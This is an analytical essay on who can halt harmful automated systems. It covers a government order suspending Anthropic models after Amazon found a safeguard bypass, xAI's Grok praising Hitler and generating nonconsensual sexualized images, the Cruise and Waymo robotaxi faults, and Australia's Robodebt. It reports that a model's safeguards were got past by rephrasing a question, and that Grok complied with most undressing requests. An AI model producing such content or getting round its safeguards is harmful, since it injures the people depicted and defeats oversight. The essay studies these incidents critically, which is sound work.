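The order greatly shortened the delay in stopping Fable 5. Amodei had asked for more time, and without the order the model would probably have kept running while Anthropic worked on a fix. A regulator does not lose sales when it stops a product, and it does not need to persuade the executives who launched it.

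An independent agency can be too quick to stop a system. In the earlier example, the right stop threshold was 9 percent, but a company that bore only a fifth of the loss waited until 33 percent. An agency that counts the whole loss but only a fifth of the cost of a false stop will halt at 2 percent. Between 2 and 33 percent, the agency will stop the system and the company will not, even if they read the evidence the same way. The agency will catch dangerous systems that the company would have left running, but it will also stop many safe ones.

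An outsider's right to stop an AI system also changes what companies do before anyone uses that right. A developer that expects a total shutdown if it refuses a request has good reason to accept a partial measure early. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month at the government's request. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that the order's ultimate effect would be that "Companies will not screw with the White House." This pressure speeds up warranted halts, but it is just as effective when officials are wrong or want something unrelated to safety.

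The suspension could also make warnings rarer. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its report led to the shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models. Amazon employees joked that their employer had "snitched". The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model may tell only the partner. Anthropic's promise to report significant bypasses to the government helps counter this, but it binds only Anthropic.

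Krikorian writes that the June order lacked a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on it. Amodei had asked for similar safeguards in an essay days before the order. He argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favoritism.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Ratings would depend on how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, since Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers only had to rephrase a question. For the most serious bypasses, Anthropic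 says it will begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It does not say whether it would suspend the model, or who could order a suspension.

A quick review would help even if the threshold for halting a model stayed vague. Suppose a mistaken halt does 1 unit of harm per day, and leaving a dangerous model running does 100 units in total. If a mistaken halt lasts 18 days, the government should wait until the probability of danger passes about 15 percent. If an independent reviewer could end a mistaken halt within three days, the government could justifiably act at about 3 percent.

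## Grok's sexualized images and a company with one dominant decision-maker, 2025–2026

Giving one person the power to stop a system should remove the delay of getting several people to agree. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is a useful test of this idea because its founder, Elon Musk, controlled both the company and X, the social network where Grok answers users' posts in public. In July 2025, xAI took 16 hours to remove code that had led Grok to praise Hitler. In January 2026, it took about two weeks to block X users from using Grok to undress real people in photographs, and the block had gaps.

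### Sixteen hours in July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that affected how Grok's X account behaved, according to a company statement quoted by The Post Millennial (2025). The update mistakenly restored old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed this "deprecated code" for making Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

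xAI removed the code after 16 hours. It also froze Grok's X account that evening but left private chats running, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Its first public response, quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), was that it was deleting the posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok published it.

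This halt was easy to justify because xAI treated the posts as a fault and lost little by silencing one account. It had reacted similarly in February 2025, when Grok told users that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, called the answer a "really terrible and bad failure" and said xAI had patched it.

### Two weeks in January 2026

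According to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026), xAI gave all users the ability to generate and edit images in December 2025. Late that month, many X users discovered that they could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask it to show the person in a bikini. *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* (Gold) cites an analysis suggesting that adult-content creators started the trend by sexualizing pictures of themselves. Users almost immediately began doing the same to women who had not consented. On December 31, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, according to PhillyVoice.

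On January 1, an X user complained that the feature did not properly exclude children. An xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. The next day, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The chatbot wrote the post in response to users' prompts, so it is weak evidence of what staff were doing. On January 3, Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

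India had already ordered X to review Grok's safeguards, a European Commission spokesperson had called the childlike sexual images illegal, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had urgently contacted Musk's companies. By January 9, British ministers were threatening heavy fines or a block, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* (2026).

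That day xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still let anyone generate images without a subscription.

On January 14, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation and several countries had acted against the chatbot, according to *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans. TechSpot (2026) noted reports that users could easily get around the new restriction.

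### How many images

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analyzed more than 20,000 random images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1, along with 50,000 user requests. Gold reports that 53 percent of the images of people showed them in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Two percent of the images showed a person who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not necessarily undressed. The sample doesn't show how many such images Grok generated in total.

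The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images from December 29 through January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report the estimate in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* but do not describe how the group sampled the images. An analysis cited by Salvaggio (2026) put the rate at about 6,700 images an hour, which would come to about 1.8 million over the same 11 days. The two analyses may have defined sexualized images differently.

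If the 3 million images came at a steady rate, about 2.2 million appeared from January 1 onward, after an xAI employee had publicly acknowledged the problem.

### Who decided

It is not publicly known who ordered the restrictions of January 9 and January 14, or whether anyone had proposed them earlier. Musk's public statements show he liked permissive features. In August 2025 he posted that a "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed. During the January surge he celebrated Grok's rise in the app store rankings. In February he told staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

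Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk was closely involved in Grok's programming and could stop the abuse on his own. She knew him well but was not a neutral witness, because she was in a custody dispute with him and, as PBS reported, had sued over explicit fake images of herself.

The rest of the case against Musk comes mostly from anonymous sources. One told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Another said staff had consistently raised concerns with him about inappropriate content. These accounts fit Musk's public statements, but they do not show that he rejected a specific request to turn the feature off.

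There were few safety staff, and they had little influence. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at rivals had dozens. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, but had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. In early December, three senior employees announced they were leaving: the head of product safety, the leader of post-training and reasoning safety, and the leader of work on the model's personality and behavior.

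A former employee quoted in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* said that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". Musk answered such criticism by saying that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). Making everyone responsible can work if everyone also has the right to stop the system. Otherwise, people may hesitate to act, as Darley and Latané found with bystanders.

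Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, gives a more favorable account of Musk. Kim claims that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, before a planned presentation to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). But Kim blames co-founder Jimmy Ba for ignoring Musk's instructions to follow the law and test models properly, according to TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026). Kim alleges that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests required by EU law, and that Musk had to intervene.

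Ba led research and safety until leaving in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Kim's allegations were untested in court when Kim sued in June, and they concern events before the image scandal. If they are true, Musk had formal authority while Ba held some of the real authority, at least until Musk noticed. Aghion and Tirole expect overloaded superiors, such as a chief executive who runs several large companies, to lose control of decisions.

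### What xAI gained from permissive features

Grok, which had trailed far behind ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps, reached the top ten in January. Its average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72 percent higher than in the same period in December, according to figures that Siddiqui and colleagues obtained from the research firm Sensor Tower. xAI was therefore gaining users while it decided what to do. Some of this growth probably came from publicity about the scandal, so it does not show how many people wanted to use Grok to undress strangers in images.

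The scandal did not deter investors either. On January 6, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*), though investors had probably agreed to much of this before the scandal.

### Musk's defense

Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. He said the chatbot refuses to produce anything illegal and follows the laws of each country or state. If "adversarial hacking" of its prompts produced something unexpected, he added, "we fix the bug immediately". xAI's automated reply to journalists was "Legacy Media Lies".

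Hacking may explain some of the worst images, but many users just asked Grok to put someone in a bikini. One person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress people had been common since spring 2025 and that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. A complaint about such requests drew more than 27 million views on X in June 2025. If this person's account is right, xAI had months of notice before it gave everyone on X the editing tool.

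Musk also argues that rival chatbots censor too much. Safeguards do have drawbacks. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that scanning images to detect children slows responses, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. This is a reasonable argument against banning nude images of imaginary adults, which Musk wanted to allow, but it is much weaker for photographs of real people who have not consented. xAI's own policy already prohibited pornographic likenesses.

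The company has also blamed its users. In July 2026, it filed its first lawsuit of this kind, against a South Carolina man accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In a November statement, it said bad actors had worked aggressively to get around its safeguards and that it had "acted promptly" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Prosecuting users may deter some of them, but it does not stop the tool from producing images for others. Dupré adds that more than 90 percent of xAI's tips to the US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation were unusable because they lacked key information.

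### Why the restrictions came in stages

xAI could have switched off image editing on X on January 1 while it built a better filter. Freezing Grok's account in July had shown that it could act on the whole account if necessary. But a full halt would have taken a popular new feature away from people using it harmlessly, and the company chose narrower measures.

The limit to paying users was a poor substitute because it did not change what Grok would produce for a subscriber. X described it as an "extra layer of protection", and it did reduce the number of people who could make the images on X. People who pay are also easier to identify. But Virginia argues that the limit "simply made that generation profitable". The January 14 block dealt with the fault itself but left gaps elsewhere. X and xAI said they would also block such images of real people where they were illegal, but Siddiqui and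 colleagues found that US users could still make them in the Grok app.

The timing suggests that outside pressure prompted the decision to restrict the tool. Months of internal warnings had led to no visible restriction, whereas both January measures followed government threats or action. Internal work may have contributed, since an employee mentioned tighter guardrails on January 1 and a filter takes time to build. That build time could explain why the block took until January 14, but not why editing stayed on for everyone in the meantime.

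### Whether one decision-maker is faster

A single decision-maker who wants more evidence before acting can be slower than a committee. Suppose the probability that a feature is seriously harmful starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points a day as reports come in. A committee that wants to halt at 20 percent and takes two days to agree stops the feature on day four. An executive who can act within minutes but waits for 70 percent stops it on day seven.

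In January anyone could see the images on X, so a lack of evidence was not the main obstacle to stopping. xAI was gaining users and the harm fell on strangers, so the company may have seen almost no downside to continuing, which would have pushed its stop threshold close to 100 percent. Fines and national bans would have made continuing expensive. These incentives would explain why xAI acted within hours in July but took two weeks in January, though Musk's reasoning is not public.

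Concentrated authority can also discourage warnings. One former xAI employee quoted by The Decoder said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." But other sources say employees did warn Musk. If so, better communication alone would not have helped.

A committee might not have acted sooner, especially if Musk had chosen its members. A more promising arrangement would keep Musk in charge of the product but authorize a named safety lead in advance to stop image editing if sexual images of children were confirmed. Musk could still order a restart, but he would have to do so openly.

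### Investigations and lawsuits since January

On January 23, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI stop Grok from generating nonconsensual sexual images and remove any that remained, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). xAI began recruiting more safety staff. But Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

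The City of Baltimore (2026) sued in March, and three Tennessee teenagers have sued separately. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had taken over xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, so the total depends on how a court counts violations.

The European Commission opened an investigation in January and had not announced a decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that EU law already required X to include Grok in these reports, and questions the value of new rules if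 regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

Ofcom also opened its investigation in January, and did not reach the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law until October. Ofcom can ask a court to block a service before an investigation ends, but Griffiths (2026), who runs its online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that this takes almost as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggested that the committee consider a new power that would let Ofcom require a company to take interim action in urgent cases without waiting for a court.

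## Robotaxis: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo's school bus violations from 2025

A robotaxi company can order its whole fleet off the road at once, and most of its passengers can find another ride. Cruise, a San Francisco company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both kept their cars on the road after learning of a dangerous fault. The day after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the company's leaders declined to ground the fleet, and California's motor vehicle regulator suspended its driverless permit three weeks later. Waymo refused when a Texas school district asked it to keep its cars off the road at school times, and no outside body overruled it.

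### The night of the Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to a safer spot and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision.

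Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had handled the crash. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected about 205,000 documents. Luu, a programmer, published detailed notes on their report, including a timeline.

The first videos the car sent back did not show the dragging. Staff classified the crash as minor at 9:49 p.m. and moved it to the most serious category at 11:31 p.m. At least one contractor at the scene photographed blood and skin on the road and apparently understood what had happened. None of the employees the lawyers interviewed said they had known that night.

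The full video became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone for more than four hours. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in a chat channel with 77 members that the car had driven another one or two car lengths. More than 100 people, including the chief operating officer, Gil West, attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where attendees discussed the dragging. Cruise's top managers therefore knew about the dragging within nine hours of the crash, so a lack of information cannot explain what they decided next.

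### Why Cruise kept driving

At noon on October 3, engineers told the crisis team that the software could have moved the car as far as 100 feet. The car had stopped after 20 feet because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor. Forty minutes later, senior leaders saw the same analysis, and the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet. West and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said no. That evening they also closed the emergency group handling the crash, a decision that worried some employees.

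Vogt and West had both formal and real authority and settled the matter in one meeting, so there was no deadlock. The teams that best understood the fault could only raise the question. Cruise had a written incident plan that assigned roles, but staff had abandoned it as "too manually intensive".

The best argument for keeping the fleet running was that this was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles, and another driver's mistake had set it off. A narrower measure, such as programming the cars to stay still after hitting a person, also seems possible, but it might have failed because the car on October 2 had misidentified its own collision. That strengthens the case for grounding the fleet until engineers had a fix.

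Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that Cruise's car had caused the crash. Vogt insisted on approving every video and media statement. At 6:45 a.m., he and the head of communications discussed whether to change a press release that left out the dragging, and decided not to.

### Three weeks to a suspension

Cruise met several government agencies on October 3 and planned to let the full video "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, internet problems interrupted the video, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. City officials who watched it without interruption that afternoon noticed the dragging and asked about it.

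California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked for a more complete video on October 10, received the full one on October 13, and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Cruise's silence can account for about 11 of the 22 days between the crash and the suspension, since the DMV had the full video for the other 11.

The suspension applied only in California, but two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere else. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) attributes the nationwide pause to the crash. On November 2, Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems. It never rebuilt its driverless taxi business, and GM stopped funding that business in December 2024, citing the time and resources the work would need (GM, 2024).

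Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that Cruise misunderstood its duty to be open with the government and the public. Coordination was so weak that a paralegal sent the federal road safety agency a ten-day report that left out the dragging, because nobody had said to include it.

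Those findings are credible because Cruise and GM, which were paying for the investigation, had no reason to want harsh findings. But the lawyers did not interview any regulators, and they left the safety of the cars to engineering experts. Their report is therefore strong evidence about what Cruise disclosed, but it provides little evidence about whether Vogt and West were wrong to keep the fleet running.

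### A fault in how Waymo's cars treated school buses

Texas drivers must stop and wait for a school bus that has its stop arm out and its lights flashing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes this to a software release of August 20 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behavior. The software in some cars then determined that they were blocking the bus, so they drove past it to get out of its way.

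NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after media reports that a Waymo car in the Atlanta area had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses had recorded 12 violations by Waymo cars by late October. A district lawyer wrote to Waymo on October 29, asking it to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

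The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered a software fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. Engineers already knew the cause, but the cars kept running in the meantime, and the district counted seven more violations. In one, on November 14, a car stopped for a student and then accelerated before the student had left the road.

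This was the best time for a halt. Keeping the cars off the road at school times until they all had the fix would have taken 13 weekdays. Returning to the pre-August software might also have removed the fault. It probably wouldn't have prevented all the violations, because the district counted violations from the first week of school, before most cars had the new release.

### The request and the refusal

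Austin ISD's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), on November 20, three days after the company had finished installing the fix. They demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. They counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had written on November 5 that it had updated its software. Atlanta's school district also asked Waymo not to offer rides at pickup and drop-off times, according to Education Week (2026).

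The Austin school district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said Waymo did not share the district's view of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo publicly justified its decision by saying the fix had worked. It believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo did not answer when Reuters asked why it would not halt operations around schools, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

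Waymo's position on November 20 was defensible. The latest of the 19 violations had happened on November 14, before every car had the fix, so the five that worried the district did not prove that the fix had failed. But Waymo had reason to doubt that one fix would be enough. In its filing, it connected only 12 citations to the August software, so at least seven of Austin's violations had another cause or no cause that Waymo had identified.

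### Violations after the fix

On December 1, another Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students. By early March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The rate had dropped from about 1.5 a week to roughly one every two or three weeks, so the fix seems to have helped but not solved the problem.

One of the later violations began with a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, which supports Waymo's point that human drivers do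 this too. Changing how the car's software identifies school buses would not prevent a remote assistant from giving it the wrong answer.

On January 23, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate investigation. The crash is not evidence of how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, but it happened at the time of day that worried the districts.

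On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin, 19 of the 25 ticketed incidents happened before Waymo finished installing it, so the later incidents must include some in other cities or some that did not lead to a ticket.

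NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, and the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it, so the fact that most incidents came after the fix is weak evidence about the rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays. The query was still at an early stage in December.

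### Would halting a safer fleet cost lives?

Waymo's strongest argument against taking its cars off the road is that they crash less often than human drivers, so passengers would end up in more dangerous cars. An unnecessary shutdown would then lead to injuries as well as lost fares. TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe* quotes a statement in which Waymo claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

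Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, tested the general claim in a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by comparing Waymo's crash rates with those of humans driving similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. They used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, for 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96 percent fewer with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo. The company's later figures, for 127 million miles through September 2025, show 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

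These differences are large enough to take seriously even though Waymo employees did the analysis. But the study's data end seven months before the August software release, and the later figures include only a few weeks when most cars were running the new software.

Even an up-to-date average could hide a danger confined to one situation. Suppose, as an invented example, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 1. If one mile in a thousand were beside a stopped school bus, and Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers there, Waymo's average would rise only to 1.04. The fleet would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

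The same invented crash rates give an estimate of the injuries the district's halt might have caused. Suppose Waymo drove 50,000 miles a week in Austin during the hours the district named. If human drivers took over all those trips, they would cause 0.15 more injury crashes a week than Waymo, or about one every seven weeks. At 1.5 violations a week, the halt would prevent more injuries than it caused only if more than one violation in ten would have hurt somebody. None of the 25 violations in Austin hurt anyone, and the chance of that would be only 7 percent if one violation in ten caused an injury. On these numbers, Waymo was right to refuse a citywide halt.

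The result changes for a smaller halt. Suppose Waymo had avoided only the streets where buses were stopping, and these made up 5 percent of its miles during those hours. The halt would then be worthwhile if just one violation in 200 would have hurt somebody. At that rate, 25 harmless violations in a row would be normal, so Austin's record cannot rule it out. Hitting a child on foot may also do more harm than an average injury crash, which would strengthen the case for a halt. It is unclear whether either side proposed a halt this narrow.

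Waymo's more specific claim, that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, is harder to assess. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations in total between August and November 2025, and Waymo received fewer than 0.3 percent of them. But Waymo had only about 100 cars in Austin. Harris (2026) calculates that there was one violation for every four Waymo cars and one for every 263 ordinary vehicles, which makes Waymo's rate per vehicle about 65 times as high.

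That ratio is too high, because robotaxis drive all day and many of the area's vehicles never meet an Austin school bus. But even if a Waymo car met ten times as many buses as an average vehicle, it would still have been about six times as likely to pass each one illegally. This counts against Waymo's claim, though most of those violations came before the fix. A better test would divide each fleet's violations by the number of stopped buses it met. NHTSA asked Waymo for its own figure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

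### Partial halts that Waymo ordered in 2026

Waymo showed in 2026 that it could restrict its cars by time and place. On April 20, an empty car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating when and where fast roads were at higher risk of flooding, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

On May 18, seven cars drove into freeway construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Freeway trips began to resume on June 25. The same committee had let the cars keep running near school buses in October 2025,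 so it evidently had the authority to stop them then and chose not to use it.

Several differences could explain the choice. In October, engineers already knew the cause and could install a fix within days, while the freeway problem still needed investigation. Cars that avoid freeways can usually take another route, but the district wanted Waymo to give up more than eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours. Flooded roads and construction zones endanger Waymo's own passengers, while school bus violations mainly endanger children outside the car. Waymo has not said which of these differences mattered.

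### Why a recall can leave the cars on the road

Under US law, a vehicle recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and a plan to repair it. It does not in itself require anyone to stop driving. The repair for a software fault can be an update, and because Waymo owns its cars, it can install the update without asking customers to visit a dealer.

Waymo's school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles and took none of them off the road. The company finished the update on November 17, its Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, and it filed the notice on December 10. Because the update was already finished, the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it put the defect on record and later gave NHTSA a remedy to check.

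News reports sometimes confuse a recall with a halt. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) wrongly stated that the recall had removed the cars from the road. ABC7 San Francisco's headline about the construction zone recall, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026), gives the same impression, though the article reports that the cars were still operating on surface streets.

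### Who else could have stopped the cars

The Austin school district could fine Waymo and threaten to sue, but it could not order a halt. The fines were trivial for a company of Waymo's size, and it paid each one on time. The city could not intervene either, because Texas bars local officials from regulating driverless cars, according to The Texas Tribune.

Federal agencies were not much better placed to act quickly. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On December 3, NHTSA sent a longer request asking how Waymo decides to ground its fleet. The agency threatened fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if Waymo failed to answer, but not if it continued to drive. NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation, but Waymo had already installed its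 remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board can only make recommendations.

A state regulator was most likely to order a quick halt, as California's had in 2023, but Texas did not yet have a comparable system. Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorization before running driverless cars and lets the Texas DMV suspend that authorization if the cars endanger the public. The requirement took effect only in 2026, after most of the Austin violations.

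## Australia's Robodebt program and other algorithms that deployers were asked to abandon

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated program known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. Government lawyers had advised before the launch that the method might be unlawful. A minister ordered the program to stop five years after that advice.

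Robodebt used fixed rules, not machine learning. It is still one of the best cases for studying who can stop an automated system, because a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, documented what officials knew and when. The commission held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses (The New Daily, 2023). Companies rarely disclose anything comparable about their decisions to keep a system running.

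### How averaging created false debts

A person's benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the government used tax records that gave employment income for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program divided the year's income equally among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged amount was higher, the government asked the person to show that their reports had been correct. Anyone who could not do so received a demand for money. Cases went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were several years old.

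Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then leaves work to study. From January to June they earn nothing, report this correctly and receive a student benefit. Their income for the tax year, which runs from July to June, is A$26,000, so the program treats them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, the program calculates that the student received A$300 too much in each of 13 fortnights. It bills the student A$3,900, although they owe nothing.

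Income averaging failed for people such as one quoted in The Conversation, who had worked full-time for six months before becoming a student. It also failed for casual workers, about 53 percent of whom had pay that varied from one pay period to the next in 2014. The government had rarely used averaging before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady.

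### Warnings before the launch

Robodebt involved the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits and recovered debts, and the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the royal commission's findings, traces the idea to a DHS branch that was under pressure to carry out more checks on recipients.

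In June 2014, a DHS memo proposed using averaging widely and stated that legislation was not a barrier. Its writers, who were not lawyers, had misread a provision that allowed averaging only in specific circumstances. DSS objected when it heard about the idea in October, and its lawyers advised in November that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. In DHS's own 2014 analysis, just over 95 percent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand.

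DSS repeated its objections to DHS in January 2015. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, responded by removing the references to averaging and to a change in the law from a draft briefing for the social services minister, Scott Morrison. The final version did include advice that the plan needed new legislation, and Morrison approved further work on it in February. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March left out averaging and included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved the proposal.

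The promised savings help explain why DHS did not drop the idea. Morrison had made clear that he wanted savings from welfare, and the royal commission concluded that the government could not achieve the amount promised without averaging. A later expansion of the program contributed significantly to the government's plan for a balanced budget. Stopping would therefore have left a gap in the budget and embarrassed the ministers who had promoted the program.

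DHS tried the process on 2,600 people in mid-2015. About 60 percent did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed, and so could not correct the averaged figures. Staff drafted a briefing on the trial for the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, but Withnell told them it would not go to her. The royal commission did not settle why. Campbell may have preferred to hear the results orally, or officials may have been afraid to give her bad news. DHS began using averaging on a large scale in July 2015 and put the online system into full operation a year later.

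### The partial halt of 2017

By December 2016, Robodebt was attracting heavy public criticism. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements. From February to August, it suspended income averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. DHS could therefore stop at least some of the program without waiting for a court.

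Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, made the system easier to use and required a manual step before averaging, but he was not open to giving up averaging. The royal commission accepted that Tudge felt bound by Cabinet's decision, but noted that a minister could still investigate the problems and take them to a more senior colleague. It concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the start of 2017.

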